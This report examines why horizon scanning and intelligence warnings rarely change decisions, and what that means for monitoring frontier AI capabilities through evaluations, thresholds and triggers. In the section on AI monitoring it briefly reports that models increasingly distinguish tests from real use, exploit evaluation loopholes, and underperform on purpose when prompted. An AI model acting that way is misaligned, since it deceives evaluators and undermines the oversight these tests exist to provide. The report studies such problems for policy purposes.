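# Why horizon scanning rarely changes decisions, and what that means for monitoring AI capabilities

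## What horizon scanning, warnings and triggers are

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of trends, threats and opportunities that current policy does not yet address. Governments, international bodies and companies do it themselves or pay others to do it, and the result is usually a report. Some organisations also prepare for trouble by agreeing beforehand to take a certain action if a measurement reaches a certain level.

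In December 2025 the British government published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sets out two years of results from the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems. The success rate on the institute's tests of self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute hoped to promote "a shared understanding" of such trends. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings will inform policy and guide work with AI developers. But nobody is obliged to act on the success rate, whatever level it reaches.

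American stock exchanges, by contrast, stop trading in shares for the rest of the day if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 20% below its previous close. Nobody has to argue at the time that the fall is serious, because regulators and exchanges settled that when they wrote the rule. Such a rule is a trigger, which ties a stated finding to a stated action in advance. The institute's report is an advisory output, which informs decision makers but does not oblige them to respond.

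### Scanning, foresight and warning

*Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015), a study for the European Commission, defines scanning as a systematic outlook for early signs of potentially important developments. The signs may be trends, persistent problems or "weak signals", faint hints that look like noise until someone connects them with other information. Scanners do much of this at a desk or in small groups of experts, and software now does part of the searching and filtering. Definitions differ on how far ahead to look. Cuhls and colleagues allow any time horizon. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (Government Office for Science, 2025), a handbook for British civil servants, uses a definition from a 2013 official review that limits scanning to matters "beyond the Parliamentary term".

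Scanners may also start with or without a topic in mind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, calls a search for novel issues "exploratory". CSER's *Key concepts* describes "issue-centred" scanning as watching already identified issues for further signals that confirm or add to the current understanding of them.

Foresight is the wider practice of studying possible futures to inform present decisions, and scanning is usually its first step. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, calls foresight "the systematic debate of complex futures" and says that scanning alone involves neither debate nor strategy. A typical foresight tool is the scenario matrix. An example from the Government Office for Science combines two uncertainties, whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed to each other. This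 produces four scenarios, and officials can ask how a proposed policy would fare in each.

Most of the producers are inside or close to government. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022) describes the arrangements in several countries. Policy Horizons Canada, which had more than 40 full-time staff at the time, reports to a committee of deputy ministers, the country's most senior civil servants. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is in the Prime Minister's Office. Estonia's Foresight Centre is in parliament, and Finland's government issues a futures report every four years, which political parties can draw on for their election platforms. In Britain, the Government Office for Science advises the prime minister and cabinet, and departments that need more can buy from 35 approved suppliers. The institutions of the European Union scan jointly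 through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS). According to ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning*, one main aim is to produce reports that keep staff thinking about future trends, which fairly describes the purpose of most of these bodies.

Strategic warning comes from intelligence work, where analysts judge that a serious threat may materialise and tell a decision maker early enough for that person to act. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, distinguishes it from tactical warning, which concerns when, where and how an adversary will strike. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a threat, large enough that officials should reassess how prepared the country is. In the United States, analysts at the intelligence agencies mainly warn the president, the National Security Council and the armed forces.

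Practitioners have never agreed on a definition of warning. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found "surprisingly little consensus" after decades of writing on the subject. The warning analyst Cynthia Grabo reserved "strategic warning" for an assessment that an enemy has probably decided to use force. The intelligence scholars Gentry and Gordon put its time horizon at six months to two years, while foresight often covers decades. Most of these writers agree that a warning is addressed to a particular person whom the analyst intends to influence, whereas a horizon scan can go to anyone interested.

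### From signal to action

Five steps lie between an early sign and a changed course of action:

1. Detect: somebody notices that something is changing.
2. Interpret: somebody works out what the change could mean, and how serious it is.
3. Deliver: the finding reaches a person with the authority to respond.
4. Decide: that person chooses what to do, if anything.
5. Act: people carry the decision out.

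The sequence has precedents in both fields. CIA analysts wrote of a "fragile chain of warning" that runs from the first signals through collection, analysis and communication to a leader's response. Proctor explains that a breakdown at any link can cause failure. Cuhls describes a foresight cycle of four phases: gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting priorities and implementation. The cycle has no phase for handing over the results, though Cuhls and colleagues had advised the Commission to organise such a handover, through a broker between the scanners and the users.

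Distinguishing the steps helps to locate a failure. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. Davis traces the error to an assumption that few examined, that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. The fault lay in interpretation, so more satellites or cables would not obviously have helped.

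Davis describes a dilemma in deciding when to deliver a warning. An analyst who waits for evidence that "the enemy is at the gate" warns too late, while one who predicts a crisis without hard evidence may warn in time but not be believed.

Sources also disagree about whether a warning must lead to action to succeed. Grabo reportedly held that warning is useless unless it does. The US Defense Warning Network, which coordinates warning across military intelligence, counts a warning as successful if it enables a decision, including a decision not to act. The five steps leave room for both views, because a leader who weighs a warning and decides not to respond has completed the fourth step but not the fifth. This differs from a case in which nobody with authority opened the report.

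Horizon scanning covers detection and some interpretation. Foresight takes interpretation further and may help set priorities. Warning analysts treat delivering the warning as part of their job. In all three practices, other people decide and act. With a trigger, people decide in advance what they will do if a measurement reaches a given level, and they are due to act when it does.

### Four grades of bindingness

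Arrangements differ in how much a finding obliges anyone to do. The weakest include documents such as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but it makes no specific policy recommendations. The strongest is the stock-market halt. Between these are the duty to answer a finding and the duty to act on it, which are easily confused.

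| Grade | What follows from the finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | Nothing, unless a reader chooses to act | Bengio and colleagues review the evidence on AI risks for governments |
| Duty to respond | A named body must reply, and the reply may be a refusal | British ministers must answer the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress report by a date set in law |
| Default action with override | The action goes ahead unless a named authority decides otherwise | Under EU rules of 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country's uncorrected deficit stands unless ministers vote it down within ten days |
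| Automatic action | The action happens with no further decision | US share trading stops when the S&P 500 falls 20% in a day |

In this scheme, an override is a decision by a named authority not to take the default action. It may produce the same outcome as ignoring an advisory report, but somebody has to make the decision and may later have to answer for it, whereas a report can lapse without anyone deciding anything.

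A precise number does not by itself make an arrangement more binding. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment". One example is when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Planners should then revise any assumption that very advanced AI is still a long way off. The threshold is definite enough, but crossing it requires only a reassessment, so the proposal amounts to a duty to respond, and only for governments that adopt it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a stronger design, in which a threshold for a dangerous capability determines who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when the capability will arrive.

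### Frontier AI and how people watch it

An AI model is a computer program that has usually learned from data how to perform tasks, such as writing text or code. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by what they can do, with no fixed figure for size or computing power, and accepts that the boundary will move. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) covers foundation models, meaning large models that can serve many purposes, if their training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A count of operations is much easier to check than a judgement about ability, but it misses the part of recent progress that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, comes from letting a model use more computing power after training, while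 it works out an answer.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, especially in areas where it could cause severe harm. The simplest kind is an exam. The AI Security Institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, on which people with doctorates score roughly 40 to 50%. Models first outscored the biologists in early 2024. Other evaluations place a model in a simulated computer network and record how far it gets with a task such as a cyberattack. "Uplift" studies compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In one, the institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Compared with a group that had only the internet, those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol.

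A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe AI risks. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists the usual contents: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safety measures planned for each threshold, a commitment to run evaluations, and contingency plans for emergencies.

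A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. The developer commits that if a model has the capability, the safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay development or release if necessary. This if-then commitment has the form of a trigger, but how firmly it binds the developer depends on its wording and on who has the authority to set it aside.

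Monitoring AI capabilities resembles horizon scanning in that the signs come early and specialists interpret them differently. Sarma and colleagues cite a large expert survey whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. They add that framing the same question differently can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. In CSER's terms, the work is mostly issue-centred, because researchers identified the abilities that worry them some time ago, such as helping with biological weapons, and now look for signs that AI systems have them.

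The main difference with AI monitoring is that the models already exist and evaluators can test them. The AI Security Institute typically gives a model each task ten times and counts the successes. Foresight units and intelligence analysts cannot test the future or a foreign general in this way. Testing makes triggers considerably easier to write, because a trigger needs something people can measure.

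Being able to test AI models directly is only a limited advantage, because a dangerous ability could still escape notice before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Warning analysts face a similar problem, since adversaries hide their weapons programmes. In its 2025 report, the AI Security Institute said it had seen models underperform on purpose when testers prompted them to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

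The company that builds an AI system is often also the one that tests it. Sarma and colleagues consider the leading AI companies best placed to track how far AI is automating their own research, and they expect individual companies to be reluctant to share the figures. A developer can therefore carry out all five steps itself. Its staff run the evaluation, interpret the score and take it to executives, who then decide whether to delay a product that the company wants to sell. Delivery is unlikely to fail inside one company, but the people who decide would also bear the cost of a delay. Government testers are outside the company but have no power over its decision. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, which leaves its findings in the advisory grade.

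## What evaluations of foresight find about its use

Governments have run foresight programmes for decades, Japan since 1971, but few have checked how the results were used. The belief that scans rarely change decisions rests on a handful of evaluations, mostly of programmes about science and innovation, and on officials' accounts of their own experience. This evidence supports a weaker claim, that some scans have changed policy and others have had little effect except on the people who took part. No evaluator has counted how often a report leads to a decision.

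### The evaluations and their methods

*Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013), written for the British innovation foundation Nesta, is the widest review. It covered national programmes in 13 countries and gave priority to those that had been evaluated. The few evaluations that existed were mostly "light", and some were largely self-reviews. They tended to focus on whether an exercise had run efficiently and met its own targets.

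She found that no evaluation has conclusively shown the "ultimate impacts" of foresight, by which she means a more innovative and competitive economy. That is much harder to show than a change in what a minister did. Her cases are mixed on whether foresight affects decisions. Luxembourg expected its research funding to grow sevenfold in eight years and used a foresight exercise to choose the fields that would get the money. In the United States, the National Research Council's foresight surveys of the 1980s and 1990s had little effect on government policy.

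*The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) compared four national programmes more closely. It could not draw on a fifth evaluation because the German government had not published it.

| Country and programme | Evaluation | What the evaluators found about use |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | International panel, 2004, with 62 survey replies | Longer-term thinking; weak effect on the direction of research; slow and uneven uptake in government strategies |
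| Malta, 2002–04 | Check of a pilot project against five success criteria, 2005 | Criteria met; an updated research and innovation strategy followed |
| Sweden, 2002–04 | International team, 2005, with interviews of civil servants | Participants learned a lot and made contacts; little sign of influence on political decisions |
| UK, from 2002 | Project-by-project study, 2006, with the programme still running | New work within existing government programmes, but few new programmes |

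The British results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that horizon scanning rarely changes decisions. Officials had made at least some use of four of the five projects that Havas and colleagues summarise. The fifth, on cognitive systems, did not aim to influence policy beyond research funding. But the responsible minister took part in the programme personally, an unusual advantage that probably led civil servants to spend more time on the results.

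The two reviews overlap a good deal, so counting them as separate evidence overstates how much evidence there is. Cassingena Harper's review draws on the same British, Hungarian and Swedish evaluations as the other, and she co-wrote the Maltese evaluation with Luke Georghiou, who is first author on the Hungarian one.

These were mostly large exercises about technology. Two other reviews covered the routine scanning that government departments do. Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, reviewed scanning across Whitehall in 2012. He found "weak integration between departments and with the policy agenda", according to Civil Service World's *New structure to help plan for long term*.

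Day told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that scanners had often chosen their own topics and written for no particular customer, so potential users could not make sense of the work. He said they then threw the report "over the wall" to policy officials, with no arrangement for following it up. Day thought the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* was of the highest quality, but said that most of the rest of government "hadn't the faintest idea it existed". He gave no figure for how many reports went unused, but cited an academic's estimate that British governments had tried to revive scanning nine or ten times since about the 1950s and had failed every time.

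Delaney and Osborne, in *Public Sector Horizon Scanning* (2013), reviewed the Australasian Joint Agencies Scanning Network. Four Australian government agencies backed the network when it began in 2005, and by 2012 it had more than twenty members in Australia and New Zealand. Both authors had taken part in the network, and they surveyed its past and present members, so their evidence comes mainly from people involved in scanning. Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence*, find the same obstacles in the British and Australasian reviews. Scans fitted poorly with how officials made decisions, officials struggled to engage with uncertainty, and nobody evaluated the results properly or showed how to use them.

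The fullest recent study is the Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* (2025). Between July 2024 and February 2025, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office spoke to over 75 colleagues and 21 outside organisations. It also surveyed staff who produce scans twice, observed committee meetings and reviewed ten years of the Bank's material on AI and geopolitics. The evaluators concluded that scanning influences the Bank's policy more than how the Bank runs itself. A committee that supervises banks and insurers gets regular updates, and staff have written scenarios for the committee responsible for financial stability. The evaluators saw little sign of scanning in the plans of individual directorates and none in the Bank's strategic planning.

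"Influence" here mostly means that scans reach a committee's agenda. The evaluators studied structures and processes but not individual decisions, so they could not say whether a scan had changed any committee's decision.

Academic work from 2026 explains why foresight goes unused but does not measure how often this happens. Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni ask in *Policy and Society* in May when foresight deserves to count as evidence. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary for public servants in Australia and New Zealand, lists the difficulties they see: foresight has no agreed quality standards, its scenarios may not translate into immediate policy, many readers do not know how to interpret it, and it takes more time than people can spare. Morrison's *The future isn't evidence until you ...* identifies their two cases as a set of British scenarios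 for a net-zero society and the joint scanning of the EU institutions. Two cases are too few to show how common the difficulties are. In a separate abstract, De Vito describes the use of foresight as "still piecemeal" and mostly limited to the early stages of policymaking.

### Two scans from report to outcome

Sweden's second technology foresight programme, backed by eight organisations, began in 2002. Its participants identified six strategic challenges for the country and eleven clusters of technology that deserved public investment. The government was meanwhile preparing a Research Bill, an obvious place to use such advice. Civil servants later told the evaluators that the programme's synthesis report had arrived too late to affect the bill.

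The report reached officials who did not have time to work through piles of similar-looking documents, and the organisers had not promoted it well inside government. Readers also thought it was party-political, which damaged its credibility. Its recommendations went beyond the remit of any single ministry, so even a persuaded reader would have found it hard to act on them. According to Havas and colleagues, the programme's most obvious impact was a series of forums for young people to debate the future.

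The Swedes completed detection and interpretation, two of the five steps from signal to action. Delivery went wrong because of lateness and a lack of trust, and no single person had the authority to make the decision.

Cassingena Harper, citing the same 2005 evaluation, is much more favourable and credits the programme with "a major shift in national research policy" towards applied research. The two reviewers may differ so much because the foresight programme, the Research Bill and a national innovation strategy were prepared at the same time and overlapped considerably. A similar idea in two of them would not show which came first. The civil servants' testimony seems more reliable on the bill itself, since they were there and described a specific missed deadline.

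The British government's Foresight team published *Future Flooding* in 2004. Defra, the environment department, sponsored the project and was also responsible for flood policy. Defra relied heavily on the results for its long-term strategy, and in 2005 the government published *Making Space for Water*, a 20-year plan for managing flood risk. The Treasury stressed the project's importance to the 2004 Spending Review, which kept flood funding at the high level set two years earlier. In written evidence to MPs in 2013, the government said the project had also influenced the Pitt Review of 2008 and the Environment Agency's 2012 plan for the Thames Estuary.

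The Treasury's view is unusually good evidence because the Treasury read the report and had no stake in its success. The project seems to have helped protect money the government had already granted, but nobody can say how much Defra would have lost without it.

Both programmes were running in 2002–04 and brought in experts from outside government. The flood project had a sponsor with the power to act on it and a spending round in the year it was published, while the Swedish programme had neither. Two cases are too few to prove that these two factors explain the different outcomes, but they recur in most of the other evidence.

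### A decision changed, thinking changed, or cover

Officials can use a report in at least three ways, which scholars who study the use of research call instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. In instrumental use, the report leads officials to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The flood strategy is a fairly strong example. HM Government gives another, a £55 million investment in new tests for infectious diseases. It says a 2006 Foresight report supplied the scientific analysis and the rationale for that investment.

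In the second, readers or participants come to see a subject differently, but no particular decision can be traced to the change. The best example is the Hungarian survey, where respondents rated as most important that people had begun to take a longer view and worked more across disciplines. The country was then preoccupied with short-term economic problems and still reacting against central planning, so a longer view was not trivial. Respondents saw only weak effects on the programme's original objectives, such as influencing the direction of research.

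The third use is to justify something officials already want to do. HM Government gives a possible example in its evidence, where it says that a 2011 Foresight report on food and farming provided an evidence base for, "and endorsement of", the environment department's Green Food Project. A department that seeks endorsement has usually already decided what to do, though the memorandum does not show when officials decided. Havas and colleagues warn of a related danger, that politicians who take a close interest in foresight may reinterpret the results to suit their purposes. None of the evaluations measures how often foresight is used to justify existing plans, and few officials would admit to using it this way.

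The distinction matters when reading official accounts of success. HM Government's memorandum lists dozens of scans that "informed", "influenced" or "underpinned" a policy, and those verbs could describe any of the three uses. It cites *Global Strategic Trends* as underpinning the National Security Strategy. Day said in the same year that most of the government outside defence had never heard of the document. Both statements may be true, since a few people in one part of government could have used it well.

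### Why influence is hard to prove

Foresight programmes take years to have effects and are usually evaluated early, so these evaluations probably understate how much governments use foresight. Evaluators reported on the Swedish and Maltese programmes about a year after they ended, and on the British one before it had finished. The panel evaluating the Hungarian programme waited three years and found statements from the programme, sometimes whole passages, in official documents on transport, health and the environment. After the panel had finished, in March 2007, the government approved its first strategy for science, technology and innovation, which explicitly refers to the programme's visions of the future.

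Other problems push up the estimate of foresight's influence. The experts who lead a foresight exercise are often the ones who already advise the ministry, so their ideas might have reached the minister anyway. A US government office raised this objection to the British programme, saying that without it "some or all of the successful outcomes" might still have happened, perhaps later. Havas and colleagues reply that a vision many people developed together has more people committed to it than one expert's idea, and so is more likely to be carried out. This is plausible, but they do not compare the two.

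Evaluations probably also overstate how much influence foresight usually has, because governments commission them for large national programmes that involve ministers and senior experts. Nobody evaluates the ordinary departmental scan that Day described, which has no customer and presumably less influence.

Most of the available measures do not track effects on decisions. Policy Horizons Canada gauges its influence by asking users how they value its work and by monitoring demand, according to UK Government case studies. Demand shows that officials want the reports, but they may use them in any of the three ways or not at all. Evaluators most often survey the people who do the scanning, although a witness to the Science and Technology Committee's inquiry thought those people "least able to judge" whether the work was going in the right direction.

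Statistical comparison has not helped much either. In a study that Cassingena Harper reviews, Meissner (2012) scored countries on the value of their foresight and found that those with higher scores tended to perform better on innovation. Meissner concedes that this does not establish a causal effect. Rich, well-run countries may be able to afford both good foresight and innovation. In a report for the British government, the School of International Futures (SOIF, 2021) described the evidence on the impact of foresight as "limited", and later studies have not changed that.

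### Why reports go unused

Of the usual explanations, timing has the best support, because there are cases of both good and bad timing. Budgets and laws have deadlines, and if a scan misses one, the next may be years away. Sweden's programme missed the Research Bill. British MPs suggested to Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, that Foresight reports took so long that policy had sometimes moved on. Walport conceded that two years of work followed by a single output "could be improved", and promised interim results. Elections in Germany sometimes led to delays or shelved results, and a change of government in Hungary made it harder to use the programme's work immediately.

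Horizon scanners can get their work into the decision-making process when they meet its deadline. Before the 2007 spending review, Treasury guidance named eight potentially disruptive clusters of technologies that all departments should take into account, and a UK Government response to MPs credits the analysis to government scanners. The guidance does not show whether any department changed its funding request as a result.

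Even when a report arrives on time, someone needs to be responsible for responding to it. Bold findings tend to involve several ministries, and Havas and colleagues think this is often why nobody commits to acting on them. Hungary's foresight panels made many recommendations, but the government implemented few of them, and Cassingena Harper notes that the programme had no champion. A British project on cybercrime did affect policy, but some interviewees thought that changes of the responsible minister had limited or delayed its effect.

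Close support from a powerful political sponsor makes ministries pay attention to foresight work, but it also makes other readers suspect that the findings serve a party. Havas and colleagues advise support that is both "strong" and "distant", and admit that this is hard to achieve.

After Day's review, Britain tried to make senior officials responsible for horizon scanning. The Cabinet Office, which had scrapped its own scanning team in 2010 (Ross, 2013, *Civil servants have built a telescope*), rebuilt the capacity under a group of permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head departments. They would commission scans and challenge the results two or three times a year. Day told MPs that the programme would have failed if it had made little impact by the end of 2014. Before that date, the MPs concluded that the programme was unlikely to deliver its benefits in its existing form, partly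 because it lacked clear ministerial oversight (UK Parliament, *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views*).

By January 2016, the head of the civil service had "ultimate responsibility" for scanning, according to *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2016). But being responsible for the capability to scan does not oblige anyone to respond to each finding. The Bank of England's evaluators made nine recommendations, including a central store for scans and longer committee discussions, but none would require a committee to respond to a scan. The Bank's board will, however, monitor whether staff carry out the recommendations.

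A law can get foresight findings used without ensuring that they are worth using. In South Korea, a 2001 law requires regular technology foresight and requires the government to put the results into its science policy. After the 2008 exercise, the government made 90 of the 200 technologies selected in the exercise national priorities for the next five years. Cassingena Harper says that continued investment in foresight there is nonetheless in question because people doubt its tangible benefits.

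A third obstacle is the kind of evidence scanners use. Civil servants in countries such as Britain learn to base policy on evidence, usually meaning peer-reviewed studies, official statistics and, ideally, trials, but scanners collect hints from company websites, trade associations and blogs. Schultz, in *The cultural contradictions of managing change* (2006), describes this as a conflict between two approaches to knowledge. According to Schultz, a weak signal may take five to ten years to become a trend, so a reader who waits for solid data loses most of the early warning.

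Garnett and colleagues tried to reduce the distrust in a three-year scanning programme led by Defra. They recorded the source and date of every item, asked whether it was plausible, and had experts and officials score its importance. They stored implausible items for later scans instead of discarding them. They do not show that officials acted on more signals as a result, and their case for the method rests on experience of running it. A simple, direct test would be to give officials the same finding with stronger or weaker sources and compare their recommendations, but none of these reviews reports such a test.

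Distrust also does not explain everything. Day had expected to find too few trained scanners but found enough. He thought the failure was in coordinating, directing and using the work, which again suggests a problem with ownership.

Fourth, many scans are too general to imply any action. A statement that the population is ageing or that technology is moving faster can be true but give a housing official nothing to act on. De Vito and Taffoni count this gap between output and action among foresight's main difficulties. Organisations that advised the Bank's evaluators on good practice recommend setting aside enough time for senior staff to ask "so what". Day's remedy was shorter and more pointed writing, with papers of five or six pages for permanent secretaries instead of one very large document for everybody. Havas and colleagues think only substantive, carefully formulated proposals get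 decision makers' attention.

Looking slightly beyond current decisions leaves room for more original thinking, as Havas and colleagues point out, but makes an immediate effect less likely. A scanner who writes only about what a ministry can act on this year will probably repeat what the ministry already knows.

The last common explanation is that the benefits arrive after the reader has left office. A minister who spends money now on a risk twenty years away takes the political damage, and a successor gets the credit. Britain's official definition of horizon scanning almost guarantees this mismatch because it covers matters beyond the parliamentary term. The argument is sound, but the evaluators mostly assert it and give little evidence that the mismatch decided any particular case.

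Horizon scanning has sometimes led to long-term policy. HM Government counts the work of the Pensions Commission as horizon scanning. The commission analysed the long-term future of the British pension system and recommended enrolling employees automatically in workplace pensions. It reported between 2004 and 2006, under a Labour government, and a coalition of other parties began the enrolment in 2012. Flood planning for the Thames covers an even longer period. Politicians can evidently act for the long term when they have a definite proposal, so a distant payoff may be less of an obstacle than a vague recommendation or having nobody responsible for acting on it.

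### The defence that foresight changes how people think

Many practitioners reject changed decisions as the test of foresight because, as Havas and colleagues explain, they regard the process as more important than the report. In their view, officials, business people and researchers who spend months building a shared picture of a problem then make better decisions at work, without citing the report. They also think policies become more coherent because the people making them expect similar things. Practitioners consulted by the Bank's evaluators claim that people who have already talked through a scenario can also respond faster if it happens, since they no longer need to agree on how likely it is.

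This defence still requires foresight to affect decisions, since a picture of the future that never affects any choice has no practical use. But it implies that evaluators should look for those effects later, in more places, and in decisions that don't cite the report.

The evidence for the benefits of taking part in foresight comes largely from participants themselves. Almost everyone in the Swedish programme enjoyed it and thought they had learned a great deal, and some expected their new contacts to help their careers. Hungarian participants gave similar replies. But these people had given up their time for the exercise and had reason to think well of it, and many would not be making the decisions. The networks may not last either, since the British experience suggests that they depend heavily on funding after the exercise ends.

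Havas and colleagues consider it unrealistic to isolate what a foresight process contributes to one person's views. Comparing groups would be easier. A government could record what several policy teams assume about the future and which options they are considering, then randomly choose half the teams for a scenario exercise. A year later, readers who did not know which teams had taken part could rate the range of risks and options in each team's policy papers. If the exercise had changed how people think, the two groups' papers should differ.

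The claim about faster responses can also be tested. When an event resembles a scenario that only some organisations had rehearsed, researchers could check records from both groups to see who acted first. However, organisations that rehearse are likely to be better run in other ways, which could also explain a faster response.

The defence would be stronger still if the effect lasted after the participants left. Officials change posts and ministers change more often, as the cybercrime project found. If new staff inherit the assumptions and plans that came out of an exercise, instead of starting again from the old ones, then the organisation has learned something and not only the participants.

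## Why leaders often do not act on intelligence warnings

Leaders do not act on many warnings, even though warning analysts address a particular reader with the power to respond. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examined this problem in efforts to prevent wars and other crises. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, cites that paper for the term "warning-response gap", the gap between a warning and any preventive action. Forecasters had by then become much better at predicting conflict, but Woocher found that specialists still complained that decision makers used the forecasts too little.

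### Failing to warn and failing to respond

*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a 2024 book of 16 case studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, divides warning failures into two types. Proctor (2025) explains the division in a review with the same title. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect a threat or to communicate it. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning and do not act on it. Of the five steps from signal to action, Type A covers detection, interpretation and delivery, and Type B covers decision and action.

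Some failures are hard to classify because people disagree about what counts as delivering a warning. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, reportedly said, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." This view treats an unconvincing warning as the analyst's failure. Grønning and Stenslie imply that the duty to persuade has limits, and they seem right, because otherwise leaders could avoid responsibility for any failure by saying they were unconvinced. But merely sending a text can't be enough either, since an analyst could then meet the duty with one paragraph deep in a long report.

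Taken literally, Type B also includes leaders who weighed a warning and concluded that the risk did not justify the countermeasure. In an article for KCSI, the intelligence research centre at King's College London, Grønning and Stenslie agree with the US Defense Warning Network that a warning can succeed even when a leader considers it and decides not to act. That decision can be right even if the threat later materialises. Leaders fail when they never consider the warning or reject it for a bad reason.

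### Four explanations

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that no reorganisation of intelligence can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, analysts are ambivalent about it, and reforms weaken over time. He blames major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Leaders are also short of time. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could not read every analysis relevant to his work.

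He also thinks that the usual remedies create new problems. During the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected refined analysis, which contributed to an intelligence failure. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials made largely the opposite error by disregarding raw warning signs that contradicted finished assessments. A rule favoring either kind of evidence would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other. The argument shows that some failures will always happen, but it doesn't rule out reforms that make them rarer.

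A second group of writers treats warning as persuasion. In Proctor's theory of warning, analysts should ask decision makers for a choice as well as describe a danger. They should seek to persuade decision makers and to prompt "distinct decision points". He calls this "explicit warning" and treats it as a separate function that someone has to perform deliberately.

Woocher uses psychology to explain why persuasion is difficult. Analysts who look for signs of civil war can easily imagine one in detail, and detail makes an event seem more likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can lead analysts to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100% to a set of outcomes. Policymakers tend to prefer the risk of a large loss later to a certain loss now. So an analyst and a minister can disagree in good faith about the same evidence. Woocher infers this from general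 research on judgement, not from records of actual warnings. He notes one exception, which is that analysts may underestimate unprecedented events because they struggle to imagine them.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that the mistake is to wait for certainty. American military planners distinguish "ambiguous" warning, when an adversary is visibly preparing, from "unambiguous" warning in the last days before an attack. Copple watched a group of officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous, and they disagreed more at the end than at the start. She recommends that plans call for action on ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness for war.

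Her example is Pearl Harbor. On November 27, 1941, the US Navy sent a war warning, and the two commanders in Hawaii could have acted on it but waited for more information. However, the message said Japan might move "in any direction", and naval analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. Although the commanders had ample warning of war, they had much less warning of an air raid on their own harbour.

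Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, argues that leaders can respond effectively only to specific, credible information, and only if they are receptive, meaning willing to listen and act on it. In the spring and summer of 2001, American agencies produced several reports about the threat from al-Qaeda, including a briefing to the president that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States, but none referred to the plot that became the attacks of September 11.

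Copple wants leaders to act before the evidence is clear, but Dahl doubts that they can know what to do until it is. Who is right probably depends on how disruptive the response would be. A government can reasonably review its evacuation plans on a vague warning, but it needs much better evidence before it calls up its reserves.

### Israel, October 1973

Israel's defence against Egypt depended on calling up reservists in time. According to Copple, Israeli planners assumed they would see unmistakable preparations 48 hours before an attack. Military intelligence relied on an informal checklist called "the Concept", under which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli attacks deep inside Egypt. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, therefore watched Egyptian airfields and judged that the air force could not be ready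 before the winter.

Egypt had decided to attack across the Suez Canal with ground forces instead. Since the late 1960s it had held yearly exercises near the canal, which accustomed Israeli analysts to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, it announced that four divisions of reservists were mobilising for that year's exercise. On October 4 it announced publicly that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel's senior commanders did not realise until October 5 that this was not an exercise. By then, more infantry and munitions were already moving towards the canal. The commanders ordered a partial call-up on the morning of October 6, the day of the attack, although they had planned to order one at least two days before any war.

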